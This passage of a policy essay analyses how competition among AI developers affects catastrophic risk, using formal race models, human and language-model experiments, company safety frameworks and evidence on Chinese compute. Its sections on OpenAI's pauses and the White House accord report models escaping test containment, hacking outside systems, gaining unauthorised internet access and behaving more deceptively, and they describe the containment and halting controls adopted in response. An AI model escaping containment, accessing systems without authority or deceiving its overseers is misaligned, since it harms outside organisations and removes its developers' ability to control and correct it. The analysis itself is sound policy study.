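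The common rule in the table would also nearly stop capability research for more than five years. It maximises the developers' own expected value and does not count what the public would gain from better AI or lose in a catastrophe. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, slightly lower than the 53 percent with one fewer developer and no rule.

Restraint by one developer lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's credible promise would slow the others. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. Rivals slow down after a small act of restraint only if Π is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, or three times *B* with three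 developers. If Π is less than that, they speed up.

### If every developer published its findings

Gan also examines a case in which all developers immediately publish everything they learn about capability. They then work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each developer's research brings everyone's arrival date nearer and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a developer that weighs the two faces the same choice as the whole industry. The hurdle falls to *r*, and the developers slow to the common-rule pace without a rule on speed.

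Sharing research can slow it down, because companies usually invest less in discoveries that they must give away. In this model, the lower investment makes everyone safer.

The result is a poor guide to publishing open-weight models, because their parameters reveal much less than full research findings do and developers often release them only after months of private use. Gan accepts that any delay in publishing, or any research a developer keeps to itself, restores part of the contest. The formal model also leaves out foreign rivals who would read the findings and criminals who might misuse them. Every developer would have a strong reason to hold back its best discovery, so somebody would have to enforce publication. Checking that a company has no secrets may be harder than checking how much compute it uses.

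### When two firms can hold each other back

The companies at the frontier can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

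A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety moves faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that keeps pace while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α of that growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single measure of the danger of a race that starts level with safety.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
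|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They race, and they can't keep pace with safety forever |
| Between the two amounts | They may both race or both keep pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

In one of their examples, *g* is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety would each earn about 16 percent more by keeping pace than by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it had raced too. Both firms can therefore be stuck in a race that both would like to leave. Each can deter the other from racing by threatening to race forever if the other ever speeds up.

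Greater danger makes cooperation easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes the race worse in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The difference seems to depend on what a firm can achieve by waiting. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model lowers the danger by stopping, because its own models are the most dangerous, and it can resume later. In a winner-take-all race, a firm that waits doesn't make anyone safer.

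Firms pause to let safety catch up if they are slightly ahead of it, but they keep racing if they are far enough ahead, because the wait would be long, dangerous and expensive. The firms also have to see each other's progress, because one that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, keeping pace is therefore possible only if the delay between internal use and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay.

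This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge raises the danger. But developers in their model choose only once and can use knowledge only to decide how much safety to cut, while a firm in a long contest can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. The long contest describes AI companies better so far, which is a reason for openness about unreleased models. If one company came within weeks of a decisive breakthrough, the model by Armstrong and colleagues might fit better.

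Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms, so they can't show whether a third would make this mutual restraint harder.

### If each developer adds its own danger

Three of these models directly vary the number of developers: those by Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan. In all three, adding developers usually increases the danger. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that speed reduces safety and that the first developer to succeed wins a valuable prize.

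Gan's main version assumes that four developers working at a given pace create the same total hazard as three, so adding a developer raises the risk only by making them race harder. In practice, though, a fourth developer is one more company that could lose control of a model. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total for three developers, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, developers become slightly more cautious, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize but still bears all the danger it adds. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers, because more developers are adding hazard.

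A real merger is different from removing a developer. In Gan's model, each developer has its own compute, so going from three to two also removes a third of the industry's computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company would have the chips of both and might move faster than either had. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits a merger better because it keeps total resources fixed, and in that model a merger makes the race safer. None of the three models covers what a single company might do with the power it would gain.

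### If coming second still pays

The danger depends at least as much on how much the winner gains over the rest as on the number of developers. If Gan's κ is halved, so that a head start counts for half as much, three developers spend 8 percent of their compute on capability and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Removing one of the three developers instead lowers it to 53 percent. Doubling κ raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent, the same as adding a fourth developer. A smaller prize has a similar effect to a smaller κ.

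Short leads have not been decisive since 2023. Gan's κ already accounts for this, because a three-month lead multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.25. But κ could become much larger if AI systems begin to build their own successors.

Developers could also agree to share the gains from winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms and uses it as the basis for a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. A firm that would share in a rival's success has less reason to fear it, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model. In the table of Armstrong's risks, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent for two developers that know each other's capabilities.

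Some competition policy might therefore make the race safer without changing the number of developers. Britain's competition authority wants customers to be free to switch between models. That freedom would make it harder for the first company to keep its customers. It would lower κ and weaken the leader's power over its customers, so people worried about the race and people worried about concentration could both support it.

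### If safety helps sales

Most of these models give a company no commercial reward for a safe product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes one. In its model, each of two firms can release an AI system immediately or test it first and release it later. If both release and only one system proves safe, the unsafe one leaves the market and the firm with the safe one gets all the customers. If both systems are safe but one was released earlier, the firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

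Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each have a system with an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and that testing would find every fault. A firm alone in the market earns 1 in each period from a safe system and pays 10 for an unsafe one. A firm that releases immediately therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period if it releases alone, or 0.05 if both release and share the market, so together the firms would do best to test first. But both systems are safe 81 percent of the time, and a firm that releases early and then keeps 60 percent of customers instead of half gains about 0.08. This is less than the loss from releasing alone but more than the loss from releasing together, so each firm waits if it expects the other to wait, and releases untested if it expects the other to release. If the early firm keeps 70 percent, both release untested whatever they expect.

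A market that punishes unsafe products can still produce a race to the bottom. The danger is greater when two competing systems are likely to share the same faults, because each firm is then less likely to gain customers from its rival's failure. Frontier models use similar methods and data, so this is a realistic worry.

Choi and colleagues also find that competition can delay a release too long. If testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to try its system on the public, even when both would earn more by not waiting. This finding resembles OpenAI's argument that developers discover some faults only through public use. It depends on being able to withdraw a bad system before it does more harm. The model assumes this is possible, but it would not be for a system that had escaped control or for a published open-weight model.

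A single firm doesn't necessarily choose well either. Suppose that a safe system earns it 1 and benefits customers by 4, while an unsafe one does 100 in damage. If the firm can sell for only one period and can't test first, society gains from a release when the chance of an unsafe system is below about 5 percent. A firm that has to pay only 5 of the damage would release at any risk below 17 percent. It would choose correctly if it had to pay 20, which Choi and colleagues calculate by dividing the damage by the total benefit of a safe system. With two firms, the right liability isn't enough, because each still gains by being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. A company would have to pay something before the disaster, such as an insurance premium, because there might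 be nobody left to sue afterwards.

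## Whether competition has changed what companies and people do

In most formal models, competition leads developers to take more risk. Real people may behave differently, and real companies have employees, customers and lawyers who can hold them back. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 includes an experiment with human players, a repeat of it with language models, and a good deal of evidence about how companies behaved. Much of this fits the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but very little of it shows what they would have done without rivals.

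### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company racing to develop a technology (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They analysed the choices of 338 people. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, gave Han funding for research of this kind.

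In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, a player earned 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

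The danger came at the end. A winner or joint winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine under the 60 percent cap, for example, had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for a race of exactly nine rounds:

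| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Two players who always race do slightly better than two who never do under the 10 percent cap, but much worse under the higher caps, where the game can become a race to the bottom. Players are still tempted to cheat even at 90 percent. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

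Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and people who liked gambling, according to a separate test, would choose Unsafe more often. But people chose Unsafe about equally often under the two caps, and their taste for gambling didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

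They then searched the data for other patterns, so their findings about rivals and position are exploratory. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous one. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 65 percent.

Falling behind also predicted Unsafe choices, though less reliably. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. When the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round and the rival Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The cap on the risk was not a significant predictor after the first round. So falling behind predicted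 Unsafe choices better than the level of risk did, but the word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong.

The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because nobody played alone. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so a player without a rival might have chosen it too. The results show more directly that people tend to match a rival's risk-taking, which is how a race to the bottom would spread. But they don't prove that the rival's risk-taking caused the matching, since each choice depended on the whole earlier history of the game.

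Another important difference from a race to build dangerous AI is that only winners in the game could suffer a setback. Under the 90 percent cap, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could do better by finishing just behind. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe eight times would earn about 17 points, compared with 7 for choosing Unsafe every time. A company that came second in a real race would still be exposed to an uncontrollable system built by the winner.

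### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player race (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 percent. Google's three models chose it more often, from 73 to 83 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 percent) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often.

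The models also reacted to different things. The rival's previous move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it did for people. The best predictor was the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of Google's models. People used all the styles that the researchers identified, and they varied more than any single model did. GPT-5-nano, for example, played almost every race in the same cautious style.

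Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which might have tested the prediction that more developers make a race more dangerous. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew, but the researchers changed the payoffs in each round to suit larger groups, so this is weak evidence against the formal models. In these races GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was in the lead and 33 percent when it was last, much as the human results would suggest. One sentence describing its company's executive as fond of risk had a larger effect than its position in the race. With that description, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe in 63 percent of its decisions when in the lead and 50 percent when last.

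There is also some doubt about whether the models understood the game well enough to respond to being behind. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time.

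All these findings are exploratory. They give no reason to think that Google is more reckless than Anthropic, because executives decide when to train and release a model, and how the model plays a game doesn't affect those decisions. The study is more useful as a warning to researchers who want to simulate an AI race with language models instead of recruiting people.

The human players were also less sensitive to risk than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of their game in which players gradually copy strategies that earn more. In the model's main version, according to Pham and colleagues, players choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap, 98 percent under the 60 percent cap and 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. The experiment showed no similar drop between the 60 and 90 percent caps, and the model fitted the data best when its players behaved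 largely at random.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The largest developers have written policies on how they will handle dangerous models, and some allow exceptions in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes the tests and safeguards it uses for the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

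The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its models would then add little danger. It would also press the American government to regulate.

That reasoning is fairly good for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model, so strict safeguards on other models achieve little once that one is available. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional model is another that might escape. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can also weaken the commitments of all the others.

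The clauses show that both companies expected competition might one day make them less careful, but neither company is known to have used its clause, so they don't show that this has happened. They also cover only voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further than the law. A company can relax those voluntary practices whenever it likes, but it can't use a rival's carelessness to justify breaking the law.

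Anthropic provides the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise and itself naming competition as a cause. In 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also cited other reasons, including the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

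### Shorter tests and ignored warnings

The best-known complaints about rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, down from several months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that automation had made its later tests faster.

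OpenAI spent about six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it in 2023, so later testing was clearly shorter. It was not necessarily worse, because a company can run thousands of automated tests in a day. The GPT-4o case best fits the explanation that competition shortened testing, since OpenAI apparently set the launch date first and fitted the testing to it. But companies also set firm launch dates when they have no close rivals.

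A more serious accusation followed in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper published it while Altman was giving a speech to present new products, including a more independent personal assistant. Executives might dismiss such warnings because they are hurrying to beat Google or Anthropic, or because they are too confident, which was one of Häggström's explanations for why leaders continue. Basu's account is consistent with either explanation.

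### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI also provides the best evidence that a developer in a close race can stop. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. The pause covered OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

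The following month, Altman told employees he was interested in coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to a Bloomberg account cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI then paused again without waiting for an agreement. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company has made since. Frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI uses its strongest models to look constantly for ways out of the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

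During the second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was also more deceptive. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) treated it as final. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

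These decisions count against the strongest version of the 2023 argument, which was that no company could stop alone without serious harm to its competitive position. OpenAI gave up part of a lead, or risked falling behind, when Anthropic and Google were very close to it. It doesn't seem to have suffered much, since GPT-6.2 Astra shared second place on Artificial Analysis's index in December. But the second pause lasted 11 days, and the signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted at least six months. A pause that long might still do serious harm to a company that could stop for 11 days without much loss.

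It is also hard to know how much OpenAI gave up. At the time of Altman's remarks, it was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription, according to Siddiqui. A developer in that position loses less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers. OpenAI also had investors to reassure, since Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding and that Altman had postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Caution may therefore have partly served OpenAI's commercial interests, as it can in models of competition where customers reward safe products.

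The pauses show that a visible failure can outweigh the pressure to hurry, at least briefly. They don't show that competition had no effect. OpenAI stopped only after its models had broken out of their test environments, and with fewer rivals it might have built stronger safeguards before anything went wrong.

There is no good public evidence that rivals slowed down at the same time. Anthropic and Google both had new models at the top of the rankings by December, so they had evidently not stopped releasing them. They could still have paused training, since few outsiders would notice if a company suspended a large run for a week or two. If OpenAI's rivals carried on as before, the industry's overall risk would have fallen much less than one might expect from OpenAI's own effort, as in Gan's model.

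### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", a broader measure than one company's pause. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require.

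Amodei's emphasis changed considerably between January and June. In a long essay in January, according to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. By June he was more worried about how slowly governments were reacting. In a policy essay that month, he took the hacking abilities of his company's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence", and expected serious biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

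Amodei's positions in January and September are compatible if restrictions on chip exports keep China far enough behind. American companies could then use part of their lead to slow down, much as some participants in the 2023 debate on pausing had suggested. A lead of only a few months would give them much less time to do so.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In a policy paper, it promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured documentation of its safety. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and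 nuclear industries use, but OpenAI accepts that AI developers can't yet match those industries' rigour.

The leaders' support for pacing is some evidence that they feel trapped by competition, since otherwise each could slow down without the others. It is weaker evidence than a decision that sacrificed something would be because, like the 2023 statement on extinction, it requires no sacrifice until somebody enforces a slowdown. Critics suggested a more self-interested motive, warning that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. That motive and a sincere fear of catastrophe can exist in the same company. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

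### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Nvidia's position is unusual because it sells chips to the others and profits when they spend more.

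Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
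3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

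The timing suggests that accidents prompted the accord. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Competition may have delayed such controls until then, but the accord is not evidence of that. It does show that rivals can agree on safety measures when they all adopt the same ones and none has to slow down.

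Outside audits do little good if the company can choose a lenient auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for his profession, partly to keep auditors who do poor work from undercutting those who do it properly. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but his worry is reasonable. Without the rules, the race to the bottom could move from AI developers to the firms that audit them.

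### Whether audits can slow a race

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves every company free to choose its speed. A company that hurries improves its chance of commercial leadership by as much as it did before. In his model, audits can make AI safer only by increasing the effort that companies put into safety, or by making that effort more productive. He calculates what would happen if all three developers had to spend more of their compute on safety research:

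| Compute spent on safety (percent) | Compute spent on capability in a race (percent) | Probability of catastrophe in a race (percent) | Probability of catastrophe under a common rule on speed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 59 | 68 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 54 | 4.1 |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, but companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. With a quarter more safety knowledge from each month of research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but it falls only to 66 percent because they speed up.

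The model probably exaggerates this response. In the last row of the table, developers spend a quarter of their compute on safety and the rest on capability, which leaves none for customers. No real company could work like that for long, because customers help pay for the chips. Gan's developers can do it only because the model includes no income from customers during the race.

Real audits might also delay releases, an effect the model doesn't include, if an auditor finds a fault and the board insists on fixing it first. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, without any limit on speed. An audit would do little to slow the company, though, because it could continue training its next model while it repaired the current one, and the accord has no penalty for a board that decides not to wait.

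Auditors could also help by showing each company how far its rivals have advanced, which makes mutual restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan points out, and a report that goes only to a company's own board can't reassure its rivals.

Gan also uses his model to estimate how much of the danger comes from competition itself. If companies stopped competing for commercial leadership but still ignored the danger they imposed on one another, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 12 percent. If they kept competing but took full account of that danger, it would fall to about 33 percent, so competition matters more in this version. When the starting risk is 25 percent instead, ignoring the danger to one another accounts, on average, for slightly more than half of the difference between racing and a common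 rule. These results come from a model and can't settle what drives real companies. But they suggest that making developers pay for the danger they create could reduce the risk a great deal even if the race continued, and the accord does not make them pay for anything.

Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but Gan notes that companies would still choose their own speed. Companies could use the regular meetings to discuss a common limit on speed, although rivals that agreed on one would risk an antitrust case and would need a way to detect a member that sped up in secret. No Chinese company signed the accord, so a limit among its members would still be open to the objection that China would carry on.

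## Whether China is close behind, and whether it is racing

The China objection rested on two assumptions, that Chinese developers were close enough to benefit from an American pause and that they would keep developing AI during one. The first is much better supported now than it was in 2023, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, although China has far less compute. The second is harder to judge. Chinese developers have kept advancing, but there is little public evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superhuman AI first.

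### How far behind Chinese models are

American models led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, from 2023 through 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. The Chinese researchers who put it at two or three years in 2023 were therefore probably too pessimistic. A six-month pause would not have closed a 14-month gap, but it would have closed most of an average one.

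In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined until then. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was about two months.

CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. In its method, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it has an even chance at a task that matches its capability. CAISI fitted these numbers to all the results and found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Some of the scores, in percent, show where the newest American model was ahead:

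| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 74 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model came close on well-known public tests but did much worse on hacking and on the two tests with unpublished tasks. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to tests it expected. Some public tests have also become so easy that two very different models can both score above 90 percent. CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, which is a reason to check its choice of tests, but it committed to those tests before it had the results.

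Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap, estimating that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The lag also varies by field. In July 2026 the British and American institutes together tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

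News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. Yet in December the best Chinese model was 28 percent below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, partly because of harder tests added in October. Months are a better unit for the argument about a pause, since a pause is also measured in months. Most estimates for 2026 lie between three months (Raschka's figure for December) and eight (CAISI's for April).

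### How export controls limit China's compute

The gap in compute is much wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That was about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The American site has since grown, and by 27 November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed it at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 percent.

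A country could have a lot of compute without any single huge site, so national totals are a fairer comparison. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent.

Export controls are an important cause of this. The United States restricts sales to China of both advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restriction on machines prevents China from quickly replacing the chips it can't buy. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, lacks the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It therefore fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC does for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about one-seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will make about 1.5 million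 chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's number, so its total output of computing power will be roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

Fast memory is an even tighter limit now. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply that year, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also reports that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

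Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by wiring thousands of them together, and some companies get round the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than in AI chips.

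Some evidence points the other way. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. In July 2026 Z.ai reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. If the whole site had as much computing power per watt as Horinger, it would have the computing power of nearly half a million H100s, about a third of Colossus 2's. But Cottier and Bye searched widely and thought that only two Chinese sites, neither of them Z.ai's, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either the working part of Z.ai's site is still small or they missed the site.

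The executive's claim is harder to believe. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute

If compute determined everything, China would be years behind. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how far other factors can make up for a shortage:

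| Model | Country | Published | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4 | 139 |
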